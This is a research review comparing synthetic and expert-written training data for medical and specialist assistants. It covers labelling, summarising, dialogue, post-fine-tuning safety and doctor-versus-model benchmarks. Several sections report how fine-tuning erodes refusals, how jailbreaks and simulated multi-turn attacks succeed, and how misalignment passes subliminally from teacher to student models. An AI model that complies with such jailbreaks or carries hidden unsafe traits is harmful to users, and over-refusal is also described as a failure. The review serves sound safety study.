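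Adding synthetic data improved scores on uncertain findings but lowered them on the other three types. Shetty and colleagues suspect that missing labels caused the drop. A rough check against a list of common terms suggested that the synthetic data left between 23% and 53% of the relevant items unlabelled. This can't be the whole explanation, because for those three types the mixture did worse than synthetic data alone, which had just as many gaps. Mixing two styles of labelling may have made training the student model harder. Some of the difference may also be due to chance, since the scores have no margin of error.

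Synthetic data was more useful when expert data was scarce. Shetty and colleagues started with only 50 expert-labelled examples of uncertain findings and raised F1 from 0.61 to 0.71 by adding 50 synthetic examples based on them. Adding more synthetic examples brought no further gain.

*Using Synthetic Health Care Data to Leverage Large Language Models* (Šuvalov, Lepson and colleagues, 2025) found a similar limit when identifying drugs and procedures in Estonian medical records. To avoid sending real records to an outside company, the researchers trained a small local model on about 10 million real texts, used it to generate synthetic ones, and had GPT-4 label those. They then trained a second model on the labelled texts and tested it on 300 real documents that experts had labelled.

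| F1 score | Drugs | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Student at its best | 0.69, with 2,000 texts | 0.38, with 1,000 texts |
| Agreement between two experts | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 compared with an expert, on synthetic texts | 0.75 | 0.37 |

Adding more texts did not improve the student model. Šuvalov and colleagues suggest that it began to overfit to texts that were too similar, all of which were about patients with breast cancer. GPT-4's labels may also have limited the student, because its scores were close to GPT-4's own and adding texts would not correct errors that GPT-4 makes repeatedly.

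In the drug category, the student model came close to the two experts' level of agreement. Clearer instructions would probably have raised that level. The experts were given only the category names as instructions, and they often disagreed about how many words belonged to a procedure's name. The study also had no student trained on expert labels, so it can't show how much accuracy the student lost by training on synthetic data.

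Mixing manual and synthetic labels worked better in *A Cheap Lunch* (Chen and Vossen, 2026), which classified patient notes by how well patients function in daily life. A model trained on both kinds of label beat one trained on the manual labels alone. The synthetic labels also covered categories that nobody had labelled by hand. This is good evidence for using a model to extend expert work, but not to replace it, because the manual labels stayed in the training set.

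### Factual answers

*CRAFT Your Dataset* (Ziegler, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) starts with a few human-written examples, usually 32. A program searches 383 million web documents for similar material, and Mistral 7B turns the results into new questions and answers. The paper compares models trained on up to 25,000 of these with models trained on existing human datasets in biology, medicine and common sense.

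Students trained on human data scored higher in all three subjects. In biology, the student trained on 1,192 human questions scored 92.7%, while the student trained on 25,000 synthetic ones scored 80.4%. But the human training and test questions came from the same collection. Their similarity, measured by shared five-word sequences, was 16.6%, compared with less than 0.4% for the synthetic data. The researchers therefore tested both students on four other sets of biology questions.

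| Test | Human data | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from the human dataset's own collection | 92.7% | 80.4% |
| Medical genetics | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Anatomy | 58.5% | 60.0% |
| High school biology | 68.1% | 69.0% |
| College biology | 69.4% | 70.8% |

The human data's 12-point lead disappeared on the new questions. Ziegler and colleagues conclude that their synthetic data generalises better, but differences of about one point are closer to a tie, and the synthetic set was 21 times as large. Contamination is also a weaker explanation for the human data's better result in medicine, where the similarity was only 1.1%.

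### Summaries

Synthetic data wins most clearly in summarising. When Ziegler and colleagues trained student models to summarise news articles, the one trained on synthetic data beat the one trained on 25,000 human examples by 46 percentage points in comparisons scored by a model judge. But those human examples were highlights published with CNN and Daily Mail articles, often as bullet points, so the student trained on them was easier to beat than one trained on carefully written summaries would have been.

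Elaraby, Elhady and Litman (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization*. They trained Qwen3 students on either expert-written or teacher-generated summaries of the same 1,000 Canadian legal opinions. Experts had marked the key arguments in advance, and the table shows the average share of these that each student's summaries covered.

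| Summaries used for training | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Written by experts | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Written by GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Written by Qwen3-14B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.78 |

Training on expert summaries made the two larger students worse, but the summaries weren't necessarily bad. The two teachers covered almost the same share of arguments (0.74), yet Qwen3-14B produced better students. Elaraby and colleagues suggest that its text was easier for the Qwen3 students to learn from because it was closer to what they would have written. As few as ten teacher summaries produced most of the gain, so the students were probably learning what to include in a summary rather than learning law.

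The training may have put the expert summaries at a disadvantage. Elaraby and colleagues cut each opinion off at 4,096 tokens, so some expert summaries may have covered passages missing from the student model's input. The result also depends on a single measure, scored by a model, that rewards coverage, and a lawyer might prefer a summary that leaves out minor arguments.

Banerjee and colleagues found that training on human data similarly worsened summaries of Reddit posts. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of comparisons with human reference summaries before training. After training on 230 human examples it won 20%, and it needed about 6,000 to recover. Synthetic data produced its best results for a few hundred dollars or less, and $13,000 of human data did not match them. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best win rates were 72% for synthetic data and 59% for human data. Splitting $13,000 between the two gave win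 rates of 52% to 56%, worse than either alone.

Clinical notes are closer to simulated dialogue because they summarise a consultation. *MedSynth* trained Llama-3-8B to write notes from conversations, using 67 existing conversation-note pairs either alone or with about 10,000 synthetic pairs. A jury of models preferred the notes from the version trained with synthetic data only 52.5% of the time. Llama-3-8B had apparently learned most of what this test measured from the 67 existing pairs.

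### Conduct over several turns

In *Roleplaying with Structure*, Vu, Tan and colleagues (2025) produced SQPsychConv, the questionnaire-based collection that came second to Graph2Counsel on counsellor competence. They turned the background details and questionnaire scores of 2,090 people with and without major depression into plain text. One agent then played the client and another the therapist, both with access to this text. Privacy rules kept the records off outside servers, so the team used seven open models they could run themselves, and each model wrote its own set of conversations.

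Two therapists rated five conversations that each model had written with the questionnaires, then rated others the same models had written without them. The simulated therapist scored higher with the questionnaires for six of the seven models. In Gemma's conversations, for example, the score was 15.3 out of 18 with the questionnaires and 14.5 without them.

Vu and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama3-8B on each set. For a comparison with real counselling, they fine-tuned the same model on Psych8k, which contains real exchanges that GPT-4 rewrote. The first two columns below show F1 scores on a counselling exam, and the last two show how well each model recognised distorted thoughts and core beliefs.

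| Training data | Exam | Exam, reasoning first | Distorted thoughts | Core beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Psych8k | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| CACTUS | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| SQPsychConv, written by Gemma | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

The original model scored higher on the exam than every student trained for counselling. But when therapists compared answers to 120 difficult prompts without knowing which model wrote them, they preferred the SQPsychConv student to all three alternatives. They often rated it as tied with the Psych8k student, however.

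The win over Psych8k is weak evidence that synthetic data can replace expert annotation. Psych8k isn't purely human data, because GPT-4 rewrote it. It also consists of single exchanges and has less than a quarter as many messages as the Gemma set. Vu and colleagues chose the Gemma student because it had done well on the benchmarks, so the best of seven synthetic sets was compared with a single alternative. Every prompt also called for only one reply, so the therapists never saw how either student handled a whole session.

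In EMSDialog, Ge and colleagues tested students on whole conversations. They used different methods to generate six synthetic sets from the same ambulance reports, and all six produced more accurate students than the 89 human dialogues did. Students trained on the best and worst of the six sets differed by only about four of the 60 test dialogues. But the students only had to name the diagnosis, not speak to a patient, so this is closer to a test of labelling than of conduct.

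Banerjee and colleagues tested general chat, using simulated conversations of one to three turns. Synthetic data matched or beat every human source at equal budgets of up to $1,000. The best human source, in which annotators followed written guidelines, overtook it for two of the three models, but only at $13,000. Another human source, based on votes on Reddit comments, made all three models worse. The method used to produce the human data mattered at least as much as its human origin. The judge saw only each model's final reply, so this experiment doesn't measure how a model behaves over a whole conversation either.

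Li and colleagues found that most of the models they fine-tuned on their cardiology dialogues collected information more efficiently and controlled the conversation better afterward. But they compared each model with its earlier version, not with one trained only on real dialogues.

### How far the other results carry over

Only some of these studies used simulated dialogue, and they asked the student to do different things with it.

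| Study | Synthetic training data | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | Simulated emergency conversations | Naming a diagnosis |
| Vu and colleagues | Simulated therapy sessions | Exam answers and single replies |
| *MedSynth* | Simulated consultations with notes | Writing a note |
| Li and colleagues | Simulated cardiology interviews, mixed with real ones | Conducting an interview |
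| Banerjee and colleagues | Short simulated chats, and posts with summaries | A final reply or a summary |
| Shetty, Brundage, Šuvalov, and Chen and Vossen | Labelled sentences, records or notes | Labelling |
| Ashok and May | Claims and questions about a text | Labelling and short answers |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Questions, articles and recipes | Short answers, summaries and recipes |
| Elaraby and colleagues | Summaries of legal opinions | Summarising |

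The labelling results apply best to the parts of a simulation that also label text, such as a safety reviewer that marks missing warnings. They suggest keeping some expert labels and checking rare categories separately. The results on factual answers are relevant to the content of a doctor's reply, but not to whether the doctor asked the right question first.

Small differences on single replies can also add up over a conversation. Suppose one student responds well 99% of the time and another 97% of the time, and a single bad reply spoils a consultation. If the errors are independent, the first student gets through 20 replies without a bad one in 82% of consultations (0.99^20), and the second in 54% (0.97^20). A test of single replies would show a gap of only two points. To compare simulated consultations with those that pharmacists wrote, the developer therefore needs blinded pharmacists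 to score whole consultations, including what the student failed to ask.

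## Comparing safety after training on synthetic and human data

A student model can give more accurate answers after training and still be less safe. Two students, one trained on pharmacists' consultations and one on simulated ones, could do equally well on medical exam questions even if one of them would now help a user who asks how to poison someone with warfarin.

Harmless training data is enough to cause this. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) examines the loss of safety after training on data with no harmful content and no refusals. Supervised fine-tuning minimises

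L = −E[log π(y | x)]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the example answer y to the prompt x. If none of the examples is a refusal, nothing in this objective preserves the model's habit of refusing, which can weaken as its parameters change.

Medical data can have the same effect. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, using LoRA, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. Ordinary LoRA gave slightly better task scores than a method designed to protect refusals, but it weakened refusals substantially. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* found no significant overall safety benefit from medical fine-tuning. UltraMedical became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe. The paper suggests that training on clinical questions rewards compliance,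 which may weaken earlier safety training.

Developers may be able to repair some of this damage. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the internal direction associated with refusal from the original model into the fine-tuned model's weights. This could restore refusals, but it wouldn't teach the model to recognise internal bleeding.

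### Five separate measures

A medical assistant can be unsafe in several ways, and a fix for one can make another worse.

| Measure | Test case | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | A user asks how to poison someone with warfarin | The student helps |
| Harm from wrong advice | A patient on warfarin asks about ibuprofen | The student calls it safe |
| Missed emergencies | A patient with a sore knee mentions black stools | The student discusses only the knee |
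| Over-refusal | A parent asks how much paracetamol is too much for a child | The student declines to answer |
| Usefulness | A patient on warfarin asks what to take for pain | The student gives only general remarks |

A student that refused every request would score perfectly on the first two measures and fail the other three. AIDSAFE's students showed a milder version of this trade-off, resisting more jailbreaks but refusing more harmless prompts.

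Each measure also needs enough test cases of its own. A student that misses 3% of emergencies has about a 5% chance of catching all 100 in a test (0.97^100), so a perfect score on 100 cases can't rule out a 3% miss rate.

### The same prompts answered by people and by models

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) make the most direct comparison of human and synthetic data. They started with Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 general prompts with human-written answers, and had models answer the same prompts. A version of Llama 3.1 wrote every answer in the single-model sets, while the answers in the multi-model sets came from four models of similar size. They made both kinds of set with small models (about 7 to 10 billion parameters), medium ones (70 to 123 billion) and large ones (over 400 billion where the size is public).

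The human answers averaged 79 tokens, compared with 243 for the synthetic ones. The human answers also had more varied wording, scoring 89 out of 100 on a measure based on Self-BLEU, while the 12 models scored between 76 and 86. The two sets were about equally varied in meaning (0.97 for people and 0.95 for models, on a scale from 0 to 1).

Schaffelder and Gatt fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which already had safety training. They gave each fine-tuned model 886 harmful requests. For a harder test, they combined 40 of these requests with each of 28 jailbreak prompts, making 1,120 requests. Llama-3.1-70B scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness and, separately, for quality. They instructed it to ignore harm when scoring quality and to rate a well-written refusal as highly as a well-written answer. The table counts an answer as harmful if it scored 4 or 5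 for harmfulness.

| Student and training data | Harmful answers, plain requests | Harmful answers, jailbreaks | Quality, plain requests | Quality, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **8B**, no further training | 1.3% | 38.0% | 4.95 | 4.46 |
| 8B, human | 47.2% | 54.5% | 2.79 | 2.70 |
| 8B, one small model | 3.9% | 66.3% | 4.92 | 4.39 |
| 8B, several small models | 2.1% | 59.4% | 4.93 | 4.10 |
| **70B**, no further training | 5.5% | 14.1% | 4.80 | 3.56 |
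| 70B, human | 23.7% | 48.4% | 3.91 | 3.08 |
| 70B, one small model | 7.7% | 64.1% | 4.85 | 4.30 |
| 70B, several small models | 1.9% | 39.6% | 4.87 | 3.81 |
| 70B, one medium model | 5.9% | 21.9% | 4.81 | 3.69 |
| 70B, several medium models | 4.5% | 28.8% | 4.79 | 3.69 |
| 70B, one large model | 3.5% | 30.1% | 4.80 | 3.69 |
| 70B, several large models | 6.0% | 50.8% | 4.80 | 4.16 |

On plain requests, training on human data reduced safety far more than training on synthetic data. Schaffelder and Gatt suggest that human text changed the students' usual way of writing more, which may have undone their safety training. Before this training, the models did predict the human answers much less accurately than text from other models. On jailbreaks, every student became less safe, but human data was not consistently the worst.

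Harmful answers from the students trained on synthetic data were also more competent. Schaffelder and Gatt counted answers that scored at least 4 for both harmfulness and quality. Across the four versions of the 8B model, 39.4% of answers to jailbreaks met both conditions. Their breakdown by version implies rates of about 57% for the student trained on one model's answers, 46% for the one trained on several models' answers, 20% for the one trained on human answers, and 35% for the original model. Training on human data reduced the share of answers that were both harmful and competent, even though it made harmful answers more common overall.

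The other harmful answers could be so poor that a user would learn little from them. When a user asked how to steal from the office, for example, the 8B student trained on human data listed 52 suggestions, many of them nearly identical. But Schaffelder and Gatt point out that if a model stops refusing questions about medication doses, a garbled answer may be more dangerous than an accurate one.

The judge's scores may overstate the difference in quality. In a separate test, the same Llama model rated human-written news summaries about a point lower than model-written ones on a five-point scale, so it may also have given lower scores to students that wrote more like people. Length is another possible cause, because the synthetic answers were three times as long and may have taught the students to give more detail, including in harmful answers. Schaffelder and Gatt didn't match the lengths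 or have people check the scores.

Neither a single teacher nor a mix of several was consistently safer. Mixing small teachers made both students safer than using one, but mixing medium or large teachers made the 70B student more vulnerable to jailbreaks. Schaffelder and Gatt suspect that several large models give conflicting signals about when to refuse. Of the trained versions of the 70B student, the one trained on the medium single-model set resisted jailbreaks best. The student's own original version had written that set, so training on it probably changed the student's behaviour least.

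This experiment used general data. Nobody reviewed the synthetic answers for safety, the human answers weren't expert medical advice, and every test required a single reply. The results are therefore a warning about ordinary fine-tuning, but they don't show how safety-reviewed simulations compare with consultations written by pharmacists.

### A competition between attackers and defenders

Data made specifically for safety training can improve a student model's safety. *Adversarial Arena* (Goyal, Sahai and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that Amazon ran for ten university teams. Five teams built bots that tried to obtain insecure code or assistance with cyberattacks, and five built coding assistants that tried to resist while staying useful. In each of four tournaments, every bot had 200 conversations with every assistant. The organisers removed incomplete conversations, leaving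 19,683.

The scoring discouraged two easy ways to win. An attacker's success rate was multiplied by a measure of how varied its successful attacks were. A defender's score was

average share of attacks resisted × (usefulness / 100)⁴

so a defender that resisted 95% of attacks but kept only 90% of its usefulness would score about 62. Refusing every request would have been a losing strategy.

People with cybersecurity experience did much of the labelling. A program first searched each conversation for vulnerable code. If it found none, three annotators from a pool of 30 judged whether the assistant had helped with a malicious request. They often disagreed (Fleiss' kappa was 0.385). At least two annotators found such help in 593 of 3,900 conversations, and all three agreed on 224 of those.

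Goyal and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral-7B on conversations in which the defender had behaved safely.

| Test | Training conversations | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 9,942 | 72.6% | 86.0% |
| Refusal to help with cyberattacks | 13,336 | 57.1% | 73.9% |

The paper reports these gains as 18.47% and 29.42%, but those are relative increases, equal to 13.4 and 16.8 percentage points. The only baseline was Mistral before training, so the results can't show whether the competition produced better data than security experts would have written. The results also don't include a test on harmless requests, so some of the increase in refusals could be over-refusal.

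### Simulated attacks with pictures

*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces MINT-Safe, a dataset for models that read both text and images. One agent plans an attack, a second carries it out over several turns, and a third responds. The attacker can also generate pictures to support its requests. The pipeline keeps a dialogue only if several model judges all approve it. This produced 11,270 dialogues. People checked 10% of the data and agreed with the models' judgements 86% of the time.

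The dataset also has 500 single questions for teaching refusals, including 100 about health and 100 about finance. The paper describes the answers to these 200 questions inconsistently, as standard refusals that direct the user to a professional in one place and as containing no refusals in another. The difference matters because a student trained on standard refusals could learn to turn away a patient who needs urgent advice.

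After training on these questions, the student goes through reinforcement learning on 7,000 of the dialogues. It makes eight attempts at each dialogue, and a model judge scores every turn for safety and helpfulness. The reward for a dialogue is

r = Σ α(t) × (0.1 × helpfulness(t) + safety(t))

The weight α(t) is larger for turns where the safety scores vary widely between attempts, especially if their average is low. A turn where the student sometimes refuses a dangerous request and sometimes complies gets more weight than one it always handles safely.

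The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests in three professional fields.

| Field | LLaVA before | LLaVA after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal opinion | 30.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 13.1 |
| Health consultation | 15.6 | 8.3 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| Financial advice | 40.1 | 34.7 | 41.9 | 20.4 |

On the two tests reported for LLaVA, over-refusal fell from 8.5% to 7.5% and from 17.0% to 12.8%, whereas a rival method called SPA-VL raised it to 17.5% and 27.0%. This is better evidence than a safety score alone, but neither test measures whether a student recognises an emergency. A reply telling a patient with black stools to consult a professional might count as safe even if it didn't say that the matter was urgent.

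Zhu and colleagues compared their method with four others. In eight-turn conversations, Qwen gave unsafe answers 48.9% of the time before training, 28.1% after training with their method and 30.9% after training with SPA-VL. With the other three methods, the rate was between 42% and 45%. Some of the other datasets contain human-made data, but they also differ from MINT-Safe in size, number of turns and training method, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from simulated dialogue.

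### Explanations that experts corrected

Refusals matter less in laboratory safety, where the greater danger is that an assistant overlooks a hazard. *LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) contains 765 multiple-choice questions and 404 scenarios about biology, chemistry and physics laboratories. GPT-4o drafted an explanation of each multiple-choice answer, and experts corrected it. For the scenarios, GPT-4o wrote the training answers from lists of hazards and consequences that experts had helped prepare and had reviewed.

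Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on half of the text-only questions and half of the scenarios, then tested it on the rest. Training on one type of question raised scores on that type by about 5% to 10%. The model nearly matched the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at identifying hazards. Training it to identify hazards improved its predictions of a mistake's consequences more than training it on consequences did.

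The scoring may have rewarded long lists, because the judge, o3-mini, checked what share of the expected hazards an answer included. Among the existing models, GPT-4o-mini scored highest at identifying hazards, but its lead over GPT-4o disappeared when both had to list the same number of hazards. The fine-tuned model may have improved partly by learning to list more hazards. Some test scenarios may also have resembled its training questions, because the researchers developed each scenario from a multiple-choice question.

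This project is a better example to follow for medical advice than a dataset of refusals, because experts corrected the reasoning a student model needs to notice danger. But the main results compare the student with its untrained version and with larger models, not with a student trained on GPT-4o's uncorrected explanations. That comparison would have shown what the experts' corrections added.

### The missing comparison with expert safety data

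None of the main results in *Adversarial Arena*, MINT-Safe and *LabSafety Bench* include a student model trained on an equal amount of expert-written safety data. The test of MATRIX-Gen's safety data did include a comparison with established safety datasets, but these weren't specialist data.

The medical and counselling projects also can't show whether synthetic data is as safe as expert data for training a medical or counselling assistant. Clinicians rated the safety of Graph2Counsel's sessions, but not of the student model trained on them. The therapists who preferred the SQPsychConv student didn't count dangerous answers, and PsychēChat had no matching student trained on experts' dialogues.

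### How traits pass through unrelated data

A dataset can also affect safety in ways that no reader would notice. In 2025, researchers led by Alex Cloud reported that a student can pick up a teacher's traits from data that has nothing to do with them, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the usual experiment:

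1. A developer tells the teacher that it loves cats, then asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. A program deletes any output that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. The student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, trains on the remaining lists without seeing the instruction about cats.
4. When someone asks for its favourite animal, the student says "cat" more often than before.

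Cloud's team proposed an explanation that depends on the student and teacher models starting with the same parameters. In that case, training the student to imitate the teacher's output tends to move the student's parameters in the direction the teacher's have already moved. The student may therefore acquire the teacher's other traits, even if the examples contain no mention of them.

Later work shows that a shared starting point helps but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on numbers generated by teacher models with a favourite animal. They compared each student with controls trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how often a student preferred the animal more strongly than every control did, and the median increase among those students. All the models are from the Pythia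 family except those in the last row.

| Relationship between teacher and student | Stronger than every control | Median increase in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
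| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Part of the signal was how often each number appeared. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40% to 92% of the effect remained in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo.

The training method and system prompt matter too. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves. When the system prompt was the same in training and testing, 50.4% of answers mentioned wolves, compared with 8.9% before training. When the test had no system prompt, 12.9% did. The effect was strongest with LoRA adapters of intermediate size and disappeared when the researchers trained the whole model. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of LoRA.

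Tang and colleagues, however, found the effect in a Pythia model after training all its parameters. Both results may be right, since the two teams used very different models, but full fine-tuning may not always prevent the problem.

Unsafe behaviour can spread between models in the same way as a harmless fondness for wolves. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained teacher models on narrow sets of bad answers, then had them teach student models on harmless prompts. Misalignment passed to the students, even when a student wrote all the training text itself and the teacher only scored it. With the teacher fixed, changing the data affected how much misalignment the student picked up, while the teacher determined where it was strongest. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the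 same topic. A teacher that gives bad financial advice might therefore be a greater risk to a student's medical advice than to its summaries of financial reports.

AI agents show the same problem. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that after training on filtered data, unsafe behaviour rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting and by 20 points over a control in another, though results varied widely between training runs. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) concludes that removing harmful actions from an agent's training data doesn't make the data safe. It also cites earlier evidence that traits can pass between model families.

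### Choosing a teacher

A developer should test the teacher model for unsafe behaviour, including on topics that the dialogues won't cover. For a medical project, that means checking the teacher's advice on money and law as well as on drugs. A developer who records which model wrote each dialogue can trace problems that appear later.

Using a teacher from a different family should reduce the risk, but results from Qwen3 students trained on legal summaries suggest that it may also make the data less effective. The choice should therefore depend partly on how much the developer trusts the teacher. A well-tested teacher from the same family could even be an advantage, since Askin and colleagues found that an aligned teacher can restore a misaligned student.

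Having experts correct a model's drafts may not remove the risk either. Askin and colleagues cite earlier findings that traits can survive paraphrasing, so a pharmacist who corrects a dose but keeps the rest of the wording might leave those traits in place. Only answers that experts write themselves completely avoid the teacher's influence, and training on those can still weaken a model's refusals.

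In the original experiments, a single instruction to love an animal was enough to give the teacher a trait. Simulations routinely tell a model to play a careless doctor or a determined attacker, and those instructions might also leave traces in the text. A developer could test this by generating the same harmless consultations with and without the careless-doctor instruction, removing any visible mistakes, and training a student on each set. If the student trained on the careless-doctor set gave worse advice on new cases, the instruction had probably affected more than the visible mistakes.

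## Deciding what work stays with human experts

A developer with a limited budget has to decide which expert jobs still need a specialist. There are four: choosing cases, writing answers, labelling or correcting them, and judging the trained model. Training comparisons alone can't answer this, because few include a student model trained on expert data. A more direct approach is to give experts and models the same task and compare their work.

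### Doctors and models answering the same questions

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, tests AI models' replies in medical conversations. OpenAI worked with 262 doctors from 60 countries to create 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 scoring criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. GPT-4.1 scores the replies, and it agreed with doctors about as often as doctors agreed with each other.

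In September 2024, doctors who started from a model's answer could raise its score, and doctors who wrote without help scored lowest. By April 2025, doctors could no longer raise the scores of answers from the newest models, GPT-4.1 and o3.

The result depends on how the benchmark awards points. As *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains, each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the score is

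points earned / total of all positive points

with anything below zero counted as zero. Suppose the criteria for the warfarin question give 10 points for advising against ibuprofen, 6 for suggesting paracetamol, 5 for mentioning black stools and 4 for a safe dose. A doctor who writes "No, take paracetamol instead" earns 16 of 25 points, or 0.64. A model that covers everything in four paragraphs earns 1.0. The doctor may have planned to ask about bleeding in the next message, but the benchmark scores only this one. OpenAI acknowledges that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers.

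Newer work supports part of this objection. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), prompts for more detail raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer length from about 500 characters to 1,900, and also raised its score. But *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that judges with a list of criteria don't reward length as such. One family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, and the two scored almost the same. Longer answers to the same question scored higher because they met more criteria. A model that mentions the black stools deserves its points, but doctors still lose points in the comparison for a habit of brevity that may suit patients.

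### Specialists with unlimited time

OpenAI's follow-up, HealthBench Professional (April 2026), gave doctors a better chance to perform well. A physician in the relevant specialty answered each task, with unlimited time and web access but no AI help. The 525 tasks came from 15,079 candidates, and about a third were deliberate attempts to make a model fail. To discourage padding, the scoring deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The overall scores below, out of 100, come from The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, and the breakdown is from OpenMFM's review of the benchmark, *HealthBench Professional* (2026).

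| Task | Specialist physicians | GPT-5.4 | ChatGPT for Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 42.7 | about 51 | 51.0 |
| Writing and documentation | 32.1 | 34.6 | 64.1 |
| Medical research | 56.3 | 58.1 | 67.0 |
| All tasks | 43.7 | 48.1 | 59.0 |

ChatGPT for Clinicians is GPT-5.4 with added tools such as clinical search. GPT-5.4 without these tools clearly outperformed the physicians only on consultations, the task closest to simulated dialogue. On difficult cases from routine work rather than deliberate attacks, even ChatGPT for Clinicians only tied with the physicians.

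General models have since caught up with the clinical version. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives length-adjusted scores of 59.08 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57.76 for Claude Opus 5. In the same report, KMed-31B beat both models on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult cases from the first benchmark, but lost to both after the length adjustment.

The choice of judge matters too. In *MDIA* (2026), Cruz and Rey-Blanco tested their company's medical system on HealthBench Professional and cut its average answer from 4,383 characters to 2,789. The score rose from 61.7 to 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the judge but fell from 67.7 to 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They warn that a length penalty may lower the scores of answers with useful content, such as references and warnings about a patient's other conditions. They also note that OpenAI sells some of the models it tests and hasn't published the individual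 answers, so nobody else can rescore them.

Both benchmarks are strong evidence that models can write good medical replies. They don't show that a model can choose the cases or set the standard, because doctors did both.

### Models as expert annotators

Labelling requires an annotator to apply someone else's rules consistently, and models did worse at it in early tests. In *Are Expert-Level Language Models Expert-Level Annotators?*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave models the written guidelines for six datasets in finance, medicine and law. One task was to decide whether a sentence signalled looser or tighter monetary policy. GPT-4o matched the experts' labels 67.8% of the time, and the three strongest models averaged about 35 percentage points below a perfect score.

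The paper describes the gap between models and human experts as about 35%, but no expert took the same test. The comparison treats the published labels as 100% correct, and a specialist labelling the same items alone would also disagree with some of them. The true gap between a model and one expert is therefore probably smaller.

The same group tested newer models in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (Tseng, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The table shows the percentage of each task's 200 items on which each model matched the experts. For each task, the first column shows the highest score among four models without extended reasoning.

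| Task | Best model without extended reasoning | o3-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations in financial documents | 67.5 | 71.5 | 73.0 |
| Monetary policy | 71.5 | 73.0 | 74.0 |
| Contract clauses | 86.5 | 87.0 | 86.5 |
| Parts of legal decisions | 47.0 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| Parts of medical abstracts | 79.5 | 82.0 | 84.5 |

None of the gains over the first column was statistically significant. Letting three models compare their labels and reasons did improve accuracy on all five tasks. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its first answer, even when another model had the right one.

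More recent models do better, at least in political science. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) repeated yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published studies, using 13 models, 165 crowd workers and themselves as careful coders. All but one older, weaker model agreed with the three researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Models also tended to disagree on the same texts as people did, and clearer instructions increased agreement for both, so vague guidelines may explain some of the gap in the earlier studies. However, the three researchers were doctoral students in political science, not specialists in each topic, and disputed labels in their data posed no risk to patients.

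Medical results are mixed. In *CARE* (2026), two clinicians and a model labelled sentences in summaries of medical conversations as supported or unsupported. The clinicians agreed with each other almost perfectly (F1 of 0.99), and the model nearly matched that (0.97). The model's score may overstate its ability to catch errors. If 97% of sentences were supported, a program that approved every sentence would score about 0.98 without catching any. *CARE* calls agreement on the errors more informative.

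A model that labels most items correctly can still be badly wrong on one kind of item. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) used a model to decide whether patient records contained evidence of sensitive diagnoses. In a random sample, a human annotator rejected 19 of the model's 51 positive labels but found no missed diagnoses. The researchers then reviewed every positive label in the reference data that rested on symptoms alone, and overturned 118 of 186.

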